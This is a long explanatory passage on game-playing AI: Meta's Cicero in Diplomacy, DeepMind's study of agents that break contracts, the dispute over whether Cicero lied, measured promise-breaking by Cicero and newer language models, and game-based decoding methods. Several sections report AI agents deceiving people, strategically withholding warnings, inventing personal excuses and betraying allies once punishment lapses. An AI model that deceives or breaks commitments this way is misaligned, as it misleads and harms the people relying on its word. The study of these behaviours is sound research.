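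The experiments suggest that an agent can stay close to human play without becoming weaker. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of human orders. In chess and Go, adding search to an imitation network slightly improved its predictions of human moves, and the combination won more than 85% of its games against the network alone.

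People depart from typical play to different degrees, so a later version draws λ from a range of values. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this version to train an agent called Diplodocus by self-play. When Diplodocus chooses a move, it models the other players with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 but normally uses 0.0001 for itself. It therefore predicts roughly human behaviour from others while choosing its own moves almost entirely for their value.

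Two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and one other agent each played 50 games, with six of the 62 human participants in each game. The Diplodocus agents averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

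### One turn of Cicero

Cicero extends this method to the full game, where the other players' messages also carry information about their next moves. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues analyse, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that hurts both sides. It has just proposed a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy.

Cicero first predicts everyone's moves, using an imitation network that takes in the board, the recent moves and the conversation. These predictions serve as τ in piKL. Because conversations are private, Cicero runs the calculation separately for each pairing of itself with another player, using only the messages that the two have exchanged. If Cicero and an ally are planning an attack, Cicero predicts the victim's moves without assuming that the victim knows about the plan.

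When a player promises a move, Cicero's imitation network assigns that move a higher probability, and piKL lowers the probability if the player would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero doesn't separately judge whether the message is a lie. In one example, it predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will withdraw if England accepts a truce, but puts the chance of an attack at about 90% if England replies angrily.

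Cicero estimates the value of moves with a network trained by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. Simulating conversations during this training would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a model of all seven players' moves together, which already reflected the coordination that people had achieved by talking.

Next, Cicero chooses its own move by maximising the expected value plus λ log τ(a). With λ = 0.003, it has a mild preference for moves that fit the conversation. It withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast after a friendly reply, but attacks after a hostile one. If England offers peace on condition that France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

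To negotiate, Cicero turns its plan into an "intent", which combines the moves it currently plans to make with a set of moves for the player it is writing to. For the recipient, it considers moves that are reasonably likely according to both piKL's prediction and a model of what people propose in similar conversations, then picks the ones that are best for Cicero. It is trying to ask for something useful that the other player might do.

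A 2.7-billion-parameter language model then writes a message to fit the intent. It learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games, but the data did not record what the writers intended. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. To label a message, they cut off the conversation at that point, added lines in which both players said they had entered the orders, and used the model's predicted moves as the label. On a small test set, 97% of the labels matched the content of the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

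Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found 93% consistent with the agent's plan when the model had received an intent, and 83% when it had only the game and the conversation as input. With an intent, the share they considered high quality rose from 29% to 37%.

Filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. Brown and colleagues trained them partly on human messages they had corrupted, for example by replacing Paris with Picardy. In the league games, these classifiers rejected 53% of the candidate messages. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intent. A third estimates how a message would change the other players' moves and blocks it if that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as by revealing a planned attack to the victim.

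Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. A message can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it but turn out to be false a few minutes later, which makes it harder to say whether Cicero lied.

### The 40 online games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

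These results show that Cicero could negotiate with people in ordinary language and do well over many games. But "more than double the human average" sounds stronger than it is, because Cicero's high score lowers the average it is compared with. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so if Cicero averages 25.8%, its six opponents must average 74.2 / 6, or 12.4%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would score.

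The top-10% ranking includes people who played only two or three games, whose averages depend heavily on luck in their opponents and assigned countries. The group with at least five games is a better comparison, but it contains only 19 participants, one of whom ranked above Cicero. These results support a claim of strong human-level play in this league, but they don't show that Cicero could beat the world's best players or do as well in games with hours or days for negotiation.

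The opponents also didn't know that they were playing against a program. webDiplomacy told its users in general terms about AI research on the site, but FAIR revealed Cicero's identity only afterwards. This secrecy made sense because several people in earlier no-press experiments said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. It made the comparison with human players fairer, but it also meant that nobody was looking for Cicero's weaknesses in the way that Pim Niemeijer looked for those of Ataraxos when he prepared to play it.

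No message during the games suggested that a player thought Cicero was a program, although one person voiced a suspicion afterwards. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself or misdescribed the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero escaped notice partly because players were in a hurry and people make similar mistakes.

It's also unclear how much conversation helped Cicero. In games without messages, SearchBot averaged 26.6% against people and Diplodocus up to 27%. The opponents and rules were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that good tactics alone can produce a score of this size in silent games. Cicero's 25.8% is therefore weak evidence that it was persuasive. Cicero also made limited use of conversation, since it planned messages around the current turn's moves and didn't model how they might affect a relationship later in the game.

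### Diplomacy after Cicero

FAIR mainly aimed to improve cooperation between people and AI. In its announcement, titled *CICERO*, Meta acknowledged that the program could only play Diplomacy but suggested that similar technology might lead to assistants that teach people new skills through long conversations. Meta also mentioned agents that could negotiate on a person's behalf. Safety was a secondary concern. Brown and colleagues warned that a program able to steer a conversation towards a goal could be used to defraud people, and called for more research before anyone deployed such technology. Cicero's most useful feature for safety research may be that it stores its plan separately from its messages, which lets researchers compare the two.

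General-purpose language models can now play the full game without Cicero's special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text and lets an unmodified language model negotiate and give orders. They refined the description until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. The online publication Every also had leading models play one another, and its article *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful ones lied to and betrayed other players. Those games compare the models with each other, not with people, and the best models of 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones that took part.

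Researchers still build specialised Diplomacy agents. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for no-press Diplomacy and still treated Cicero as the state of the art, testing its agent against Cicero with and without search.

Meta released Cicero's code and models and invited researchers to apply for access to the game data. Members of the team have since applied its ideas elsewhere, as Noam Brown has at OpenAI. Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina, who had worked on piKL from the start, adapted it to choose among a language model's answers.

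## Honesty and control in Diplomacy-playing agents

Nobody can enforce a promise in Diplomacy. In December 2022, weeks after Meta announced Cicero, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, a study of how reliable such promises are when programs make them. They started with agents that could play without messages and gave them a way to make agreements. The agents exchanged formal contracts instead of English sentences, so the researchers could check each promise exactly against the orders that followed.

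### Contracts and sanctions

A contract in this study limits what two players may do on the next turn. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is a peace contract, which bars each player from moving into a region the other occupies, entering or holding the other's supply centres, or helping anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists exact orders for every unit of both players. Each player proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses a single contract from those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy proposal tends to fail.

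The agents look for good contracts by simulating the next turn. They aim for the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over having no deal. For example, a deal that adds 3 percentage points to one player's chance of winning and 2 to the other's has a product of 6, so it beats a deal that adds 4 and 1, which has a product of 4.

When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The stronger type of these "deviators" assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move, whether or not the contract allowed it. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

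One defence was to stop negotiating with a deviator for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the deviator's advantage. A stronger defence was to use sanctioning agents, which punish a deviator after it breaks a contract by choosing the move that maximises their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. An ordinary agent would pick the first move, but a sanctioning agent picks the second because it lowers the deviator's chance by 15 points and its own by only 3. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents.

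The researchers also tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. Under Mutual Proposal, it broke contracts late, on average around turn 82 in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose.

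Sanctions therefore made nearly all the agreements reliable, but only by making it disadvantageous to break them. The tuned agent still broke its word once punishment was no longer a threat. The sanctions were also not fully stable, because punishing a deviator puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so an agent that keeps learning might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system of reputations, might help.

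### What Cicero's developers and critics meant by honesty

A player can break an agreement without having lied. Suppose France promises to support England in the North Sea. If France already plans to attack, it has made a false statement about its present intent. If France means the promise but later gets a better offer from Germany, it has changed its plan. If France plans an attack and doesn't mention it, that is a strategic omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* discusses a "statement condition" for lying, under which silence can deceive but can't be a lie.

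Meta mainly claimed that Cicero was honest about what it intended at the time. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". When the team answered questions on Reddit that December, it wrote from the account MetaAI_Official that Cicero might change its mind but did not intentionally lie. Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player on the team, added that Cicero "lied" only by accident, because its messages matched its plans when it sent them and the plans changed later.

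In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game logs and called Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A pattern of making and breaking promises can meet this definition even if each promise was sincere when made. They also argue that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept.

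In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promises to defend England if anyone invades there, before telling Germany that they are ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack.

That order of events would be strong evidence of a lie by a human player, but it is weaker evidence here because Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that each message could have matched Cicero's plan at that moment, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception because England was still misled. We can't tell from the messages alone what Cicero planned when it wrote to England. There may also have been no plan behind the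 promise, since a list of orders can't easily express what Cicero would do "if anyone invades".

Two other cases look more like changes of plan. Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Both cases are compatible with Meta's claim about present intent, but in both Cicero failed to keep a commitment. They also count against a stronger claim by team member Mike Lewis, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Cicero chose its attacks on allies, like its other moves, for their expected value.

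In another example, a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute outage, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was plainly false, and no change of plan explains it. But Cicero's plans contained only game orders and didn't affect what it said about its personal life. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the language model invented such details, which are common in human players' chat, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have won the player's trust, but it was probably imitated small talk rather than part of a strategy.

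Cicero was designed to omit information strategically. When the choice of message mattered enough, it compared eight candidates and discarded the three worst for its expected score. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce a plan to play rock. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff said that Cicero didn't volunteer information without a purpose but would usually answer a direct question honestly. The same filter could also block a message correcting an earlier promise if the correction would warn the victim of an attack. Even if the promise was sincere when Cicero made it, that silence could harm an ally as much as a lie.

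### How often Cicero broke its word

Selected examples can't show how common this behaviour was. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew they faced a program. They entered their planned moves before negotiating, then marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed were lies. This marking method came from *It Takes Two to Lie*, an earlier study of human Diplomacy games.

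The researchers also trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the final orders. It found broken commitments at these rates:

| Sender | Recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Human | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 0.57% |
| Human | Cicero | 1.2% |
| Human | Human | 1.5% |

Cicero thus appeared to break its word less often than people did, but players suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Players also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2% of their messages to one another (45 of 2,276).

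The broken-commitment rates are rough estimates. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the cases the detector flagged were real broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked for specific moves, so it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance. It also counted broken promises that were sincere when made, so it doesn't directly test Meta's claim about present intent.

Given these results, "expert liar" seems to exaggerate Cicero's usual behaviour. But a low rate of broken promises doesn't prove that they were harmless. DeepMind's tuned deviator, for example, broke only 0.2% to 0.3% of its contracts, but it broke them when doing so was most useful.

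Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt to persuade as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally skilled. Cicero's advantage seems to have come mostly from tactics. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the researchers varied what three of the seven players could say. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages, which was within the margin of error, whereas playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

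### What a readable plan makes controllable

Noam Brown takes a more favourable view of Cicero's design. In a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that many people in AI safety had been "really happy" with Cicero because it was controllable. Its messages depended on concrete actions that people could read, and several researchers told him that this might be a good way to make such systems safe.

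This is one developer's recollection, and the reaction at the time was more mixed. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, another LessWrong post, tentatively concluded that Cicero had not advanced AI's abilities in strategy or deception. It expressed more concern about the culture at laboratories like Meta's.

Because Cicero stores its plan separately from its messages, researchers can change the planned orders and see how the message changes. A language model that only produces text has no such list of orders. In five games played by an early version of Cicero, however, annotators found that 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan behind them. Bakhtin and colleagues' filter caught 65% of such messages.

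Cicero filled in its plan for later turns with a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year didn't reflect a move its strategic search had chosen.

Linking an agent's messages to its plan does not make the plan honest. Cicero mildly preferred moves that fit the conversation, adding to each move's value 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a human would play it, but this preference was easy to outweigh. If people who have made a promise are ten times as likely to keep it as to attack, keeping it has an advantage of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero would still attack if that raised its expected share of the score by more than 0.7 percentage points.

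A developer could raise the penalty for breaking a promise, or add a rule against attacking an ally without warning. The readable plan would make such a rule easier to enforce, but Cicero's objective didn't include one. An agent could also commit the kind of fraud that Cicero's developers warned about while sending messages that matched its plans perfectly. The design also benefits from the simplicity of Diplomacy, where a complete plan for one turn is a short list of legal orders. A plan for running a business or giving medical advice would be much harder to write down and check.

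### Broken promises by language models

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) reuses Cicero's model for valuing positions to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The method is based on what the proposer could gain and what the recipient could lose, so it doesn't depend on suspicious wording.

Duffy and colleagues measured how often general-purpose language models keep their promises by comparing what each model promised while playing France with its next set of orders. The promises the models broke most often were to support another player or join an attack. The models also differed in what they promised. Neutrality accounted for 48.8% of Qwen3's promises and 41.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, while Kimi K2 made twice as many promises of attack as the other models. Each model played only eight games, so the differences between models are uncertain.

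*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier language models in simpler games where each player publicly announces a move before choosing one. The models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time on average, with most models between 54% and 68%. The average differed by about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five.

Opportunities for deception varied greatly from game to game, so a low rate of one type of lie may mean only that the game offered few chances to tell it. The study counts every departure as a lie, but a departure alone doesn't show whether the model meant to keep its promise when it announced the move. The 56.6% is also a share of announced moves, while Cicero's 0.76% is a share of all its messages to people, most of which may have contained no promise. The two figures therefore can't show that newer models are less honest than Cicero.

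## Choosing a language model's answers by solving a game

A language model often gives conflicting answers to the same question. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) resolves the conflict by having the model play a game with itself, using piKL, the planning algorithm from Cicero. Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina had both worked on Cicero. Jacob, Farina and Jacob Andreas were at MIT and Yikang Shen was at the MIT-IBM AI Lab, so this was mostly university research that reused an algorithm from Meta's project.

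### Two ways to ask the same question

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Decoding turns these probabilities into an answer. For a multiple-choice question, one method is to ask the model for the correct answer and take the option with the highest probability. Another is to show the model each option in turn, ask whether it is correct, and take the option the model rates most likely to be correct. A consistent model would choose the same option both ways.

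*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) compared the two methods on two sizes of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The methods gave different answers to about 60% of questions on average, from 46% on easy science questions to 69% on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Neither method is reliably better. A model that generates an answer may favour a common phrase over a rarer one that is just as correct, such as "heart attack" over "myocardial infarction" (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, 2026). A model that grades answers may be badly calibrated or sensitive to how the question is worded. Rodriguez and colleagues write that even frontier models generate answers that the same models then judge to be wrong.

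### The rules of the consensus game

The game has two players, a generator and a discriminator, and the same language model supplies the starting probabilities for both. The game starts with a random label, either "correct" or "incorrect" with equal probability, which only the generator sees. The generator then picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the label. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

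The players have the same interests, so the difficulty is coordination. They do best if the generator uses different answers for the two labels and the discriminator knows which answers go with which label. But the rules don't require the answers labelled "correct" to be true. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator sends "Nairobi" for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect", and the discriminator interprets them that way, both players always earn 1. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

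Jacob and colleagues therefore added KL regularisation, which penalises each player for moving away from the language model's original probabilities, much as Cicero penalised moving away from human play. They hope that the model already favours correct answers in at least one of its two roles, and that staying close to it will lead the players to a sensible equilibrium.

### Equilibrium-ranking on one question

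The procedure for solving the game is called equilibrium-ranking. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" might have two candidate answers, Canberra and Sydney. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. Ask the model for a correct answer, then for an incorrect one, and record the probability of each candidate. Also ask whether each candidate is correct.
2. Rescale these numbers into starting strategies. For the generator, divide a candidate's probability under the "correct" prompt by its total under both prompts. This gives 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for Canberra and 0.70/1.30 = 0.54 for Sydney, or 0.44 and 0.56 once they add up to one. The step removes some of the advantage of answers that are common whatever the prompt. A similar rescaling gives the discriminator's strategy.
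3. Let the two players adjust to each other over 5,000 rounds.
4. Rank the candidates by either player's final strategy.

| | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when asked for a correct answer | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability when asked for an incorrect answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability of grading the candidate as correct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Generator's starting strategy for "correct" | 0.44 | 0.56 |
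| Discriminator's starting probability of "correct" | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Generator's final strategy for "correct" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Discriminator's final probability of "correct" | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |

In the third step, the generator's probability of choosing answer y for a given label after t rounds is proportional to

exp{[Q(y) + λ log π₁(y)] / [1/(ηt) + λ]}.

Here π₁(y) is the starting probability and η is a learning rate. Q(y) is half the average probability the discriminator has so far given to that label when shown y. The factor of one half is there because each label comes up half the time. As t grows, 1/(ηt) approaches zero and the expression approaches π₁(y) exp(Q(y)/λ), which is the piKL formula. The discriminator updates by the same rule with the roles reversed.

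Jacob and colleagues set both λ and η to 0.1, which makes the penalty fairly light. If the discriminator's probability that an answer is correct rises from 0 to 1, Q rises by 0.5 and the answer's weight is multiplied by e⁵, about 148. Small preferences therefore reinforce each other until both players are nearly certain. Canberra wins here because the discriminator favours it more strongly than the generator favours Sydney.

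### Why agreement need not mean truth

With the same invented numbers and the same penalty, there is another equilibrium in which both players treat Sydney as correct with at least 98% probability. The penalty leaves this bad equilibrium in place and only affects which equilibrium the players reach from their starting point. If the discriminator's ratings for the two cities had been swapped, the procedure would have ended at Sydney and looked just as certain. The final probabilities measure how far the players have converged, so a value of 0.99 is not a 99% chance of being right.

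In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object mainly that the game rewards agreement, so a discriminator that would honestly reject a wrong answer can get a higher reward by accepting it.

Using different models for the two roles may not solve the problem, because different models also share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the frontier models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models had more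 errors in common, so agreement may become less informative as models improve.

### What the benchmarks showed

Jacob and colleagues tested LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) on six benchmarks. Four consist of multiple-choice questions: MMLU covers many academic subjects, ARC covers school science, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HHH asks which response is more helpful, honest and harmless. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. These are some of the multiple-choice results, in per cent correct:

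| Benchmark and model | Ordinary ranking by probability | Generator's starting strategy | Discriminator's starting strategy | Equilibrium-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The best-known result is that LLaMA-7B with equilibrium-ranking outscored much larger models. On ARC-Challenge it scored 58.3%, compared with 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for Google's PaLM-540B. On RACE-High it scored 56.4%, compared with 51.6% and 49.1%. But the larger models' scores came from earlier papers that didn't use equilibrium-ranking, so the comparison shows how much of LLaMA-7B's knowledge ordinary decoding left unused, not that it contained more knowledge than the larger models.

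The game seems to account for only part of the gains in the table. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-7B gained 11 points over ordinary ranking, but 9.2 of them came from the rescaling in the second step. On MMLU with LLaMA-13B, by contrast, neither starting strategy helped much and the game added more than 3 points. The game may be most useful because it usually does about as well as the better of its two players, and no one has to know in advance which player that is.

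Solving the game doesn't always improve results, and some of the gains are small. On HHH, LLaMA-13B scored 8 points lower with the game than its discriminator did alone, although different penalty settings raised the score to 70.6%. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B gained about a point. For LLaMA-13B, the generator's final strategy scored 39.8%, compared with 33.1% for ordinary decoding, but the discriminator alone scored 39.1%. On GSM8K, the discriminator's final strategy beat a majority vote among 20 sampled solutions by half a point or less.

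Each round of the game took about 40 microseconds, so 5,000 rounds add only about a fifth of a second after the model has scored the candidate answers.

### DeepMind's solvers for dialogue

The consensus game chooses among answers to a question that has a right answer. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind instead used games to decide how a model should negotiate or argue. Several of them, including Marc Lanctot and Karl Tuyls, had worked on PSRO.

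A conversation has far too many possible sentences for a solver to consider each one. Gemp and colleagues therefore defined a move as an instruction to the language model, which then writes the message. They tested three kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Moves | What determines the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | Which day to propose | How much each player values the agreed day |
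| Trading fruit | A tone, such as calm, assertive or submissive | The change in the value of each player's basket |
| Public debate | An appeal to logic, emotion or character | Which side argued better |

The same instruction can produce different messages, so the model's wording is a chance event in the game, like the deal of a card. When the conversation ends, another language model reads it and assigns the payoffs. The solver, counterfactual regret minimisation, returns a probability for each instruction at each point in the tree of possible conversations.

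Over 200 generated games of each kind, a player who switched from an unguided model to the solver's advice gained an average of 0.106 in debate, 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in trading. Once both players followed the advice, neither could gain more than about 0.02 by doing something else. The solver therefore worked on the games the researchers had built, but whether its advice would help in a real negotiation depends on how well the language model scores the outcomes. The larger of two PaLM 2 models often had an error below 10% on simple trades and meetings, but there is no such check for who won a debate. The model also didn't always follow instructions recognisably, as a classifier identified the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 debate messages.

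The researchers also used PSRO to invent new moves. In the fruit game, it started with four instructions and added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". To avoid solving every new conversation from scratch, they trained a small network to imitate the solver. In a game where players could choose between this network's guidance and the unguided model, they chose the guidance about 76% of the time when trading fruit but only 44% when scheduling.

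Building the tree requires many calls to a language model, and the researchers list this cost as a major limitation. They also warn that strategic agents could exploit people, and that individually rational agents can still produce bad results for the group. Unlike the consensus game, this method makes a model better at maximizing whatever payoffs it is given, so its effect on safety depends on those payoffs.

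### Later decoding games

Zhang and colleagues were among the first to revise the consensus game. In their version, both players rank the candidates and succeed when their rankings match. Four candidates have 24 possible rankings, and each gives an equilibrium. To exclude useless equilibria, they require the generator to behave differently when the label is "correct" than when it is "incorrect". This rules out answers that carry no information, but it would not rule out the Nairobi equilibrium. Their method converged much faster, taking about 100 rounds in one case where the consensus game took 3,000, but average accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.1%.

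Hagen, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering*, adapted this method to questions about medical images, where two candidates may mean the same thing ("liver" and "hepatic region"). Their version stops once the remaining disagreement is only between near-synonyms. Compared with ordinary decoding, accuracy changed as follows for three sizes of the Qwen model:

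| Model size | Radiology questions | Pathology questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | +3.5 points | +2.2 points |
| 4 billion | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion | −1.2 | +1.2 |

The benefit had mostly disappeared by 8 billion parameters, which is still a small model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, taking the answer the verifier initially rated highest did slightly better than playing the game, on both sets of questions.

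Chen and colleagues found something similar when they reran equilibrium-ranking on three newer models of about 7 billion parameters and took a majority vote. Equilibrium-ranking scored 77.5% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 77.0% for ordinary ranking, but it scored slightly lower than ordinary ranking on MMLU. The large gains of 2023 may therefore have depended on the weaknesses of the first LLaMA models.

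Their alternative uses several discriminators, or judges, built from different models and scores each one by comparing its verdicts with the others'. For each pair of judges, they count how often both say "correct" (a), both say "incorrect" (d), and each of the two ways they disagree (b and c). They calculate ad − bc on two separate batches of questions and multiply the two results to get the score. A judge that always says "correct" scores zero, because d and either b or c are then zero. The majority vote reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, about 4 points above the best single judge before the game.

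Chen and colleagues prove that truthful reporting maximises a judge's expected reward. However, a judge that reversed every verdict would earn the same reward, so the reward encourages informative verdicts, but whether their labels are correct depends on the starting point. The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, and the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues measured among frontier models are evidence against that assumption.

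In *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research India used a game to check individual steps of reasoning about images. Three judges score each step for whether it fits the image, follows logically and stays on topic. Each judge then moves its score towards the others' average, with a penalty for moving away from its original score. The system accepts a step if the resulting average is high and the scores are close together. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6 points on five benchmarks and by 22.2 on a sixth, where an existing trained critic also raised it by 18.3.

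The game adds less here than it might seem to. If each of the three judges gives equal weight to its own score and the group's, solving the equations leaves the average unchanged and shrinks each score's distance from it to 40% of what it was. A rule that checked the original average and spread would therefore make the same decisions. Sinha and colleagues use somewhat different weights, so their rule isn't exactly equivalent, but the useful idea is to reject steps on which the judges disagree.

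*Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) treats each word position as a player whose payoff is the log probability of its word given all the others. The method repeatedly replaces the word whose payoff can improve most, until no single replacement helps. In one example, it changes "Barcelona" to "Madrid" in "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which raises the sentence's probability by a factor of 1.26. The researchers caution that more probable text is not necessarily more accurate. With this method, models with about 400 million parameters beat some models many times their size on reading questions, but the researchers fixed each answer's length to match the reference answer. The method also needs far more computation than ordinary decoding.

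### Use in reasoning models

None of these papers reports that a company uses equilibrium-ranking in a deployed model. Most of the tests used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the method needs a short list of candidate answers and access to the model's probabilities. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, so a model can propose an answer, check it and change it within one response. This uses much more test-time compute (computation at the time of use) than the consensus game, but the model can find an answer that was not on any list. The two approaches can be combined, but when Jacob and colleagues used the game with written-out reasoning on GSM8K, it added little.

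The generator and grader still disagree, which is the problem that motivated the game, but training can reduce the disagreement directly. Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tune the generator to rank answers as the model's own grader does. They first subtract each answer's log probability under a prompt that asks for incorrect answers, much like the rescaling step in equilibrium-ranking. A model trained this way can answer without playing the game.

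Some systems still treat agreement as a sign that a reasoning model has finished. They ask for an interim answer several times and stop the model once the answers match. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which a small reasoning model's interim answers agreed on something wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only 24.6% of these cases. In 56.7%, it had not yet converged on any answer, so stopping early cut off reasoning that might have corrected the mistake.

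### Truthfulness and safety

More accurate answers make a model safer to rely on, especially in medicine, but they also make it more capable and more valuable to sell. Jacob and colleagues presented their work as a way to improve truthfulness and consistency, and most of their benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning. The benchmark closest to safety is HHH, where the prompt for "incorrect" answers described an unhelpful, dishonest and harmful assistant. On HHH, the game improved the smaller model's score, but with the larger model it scored well below that model's own discriminator.

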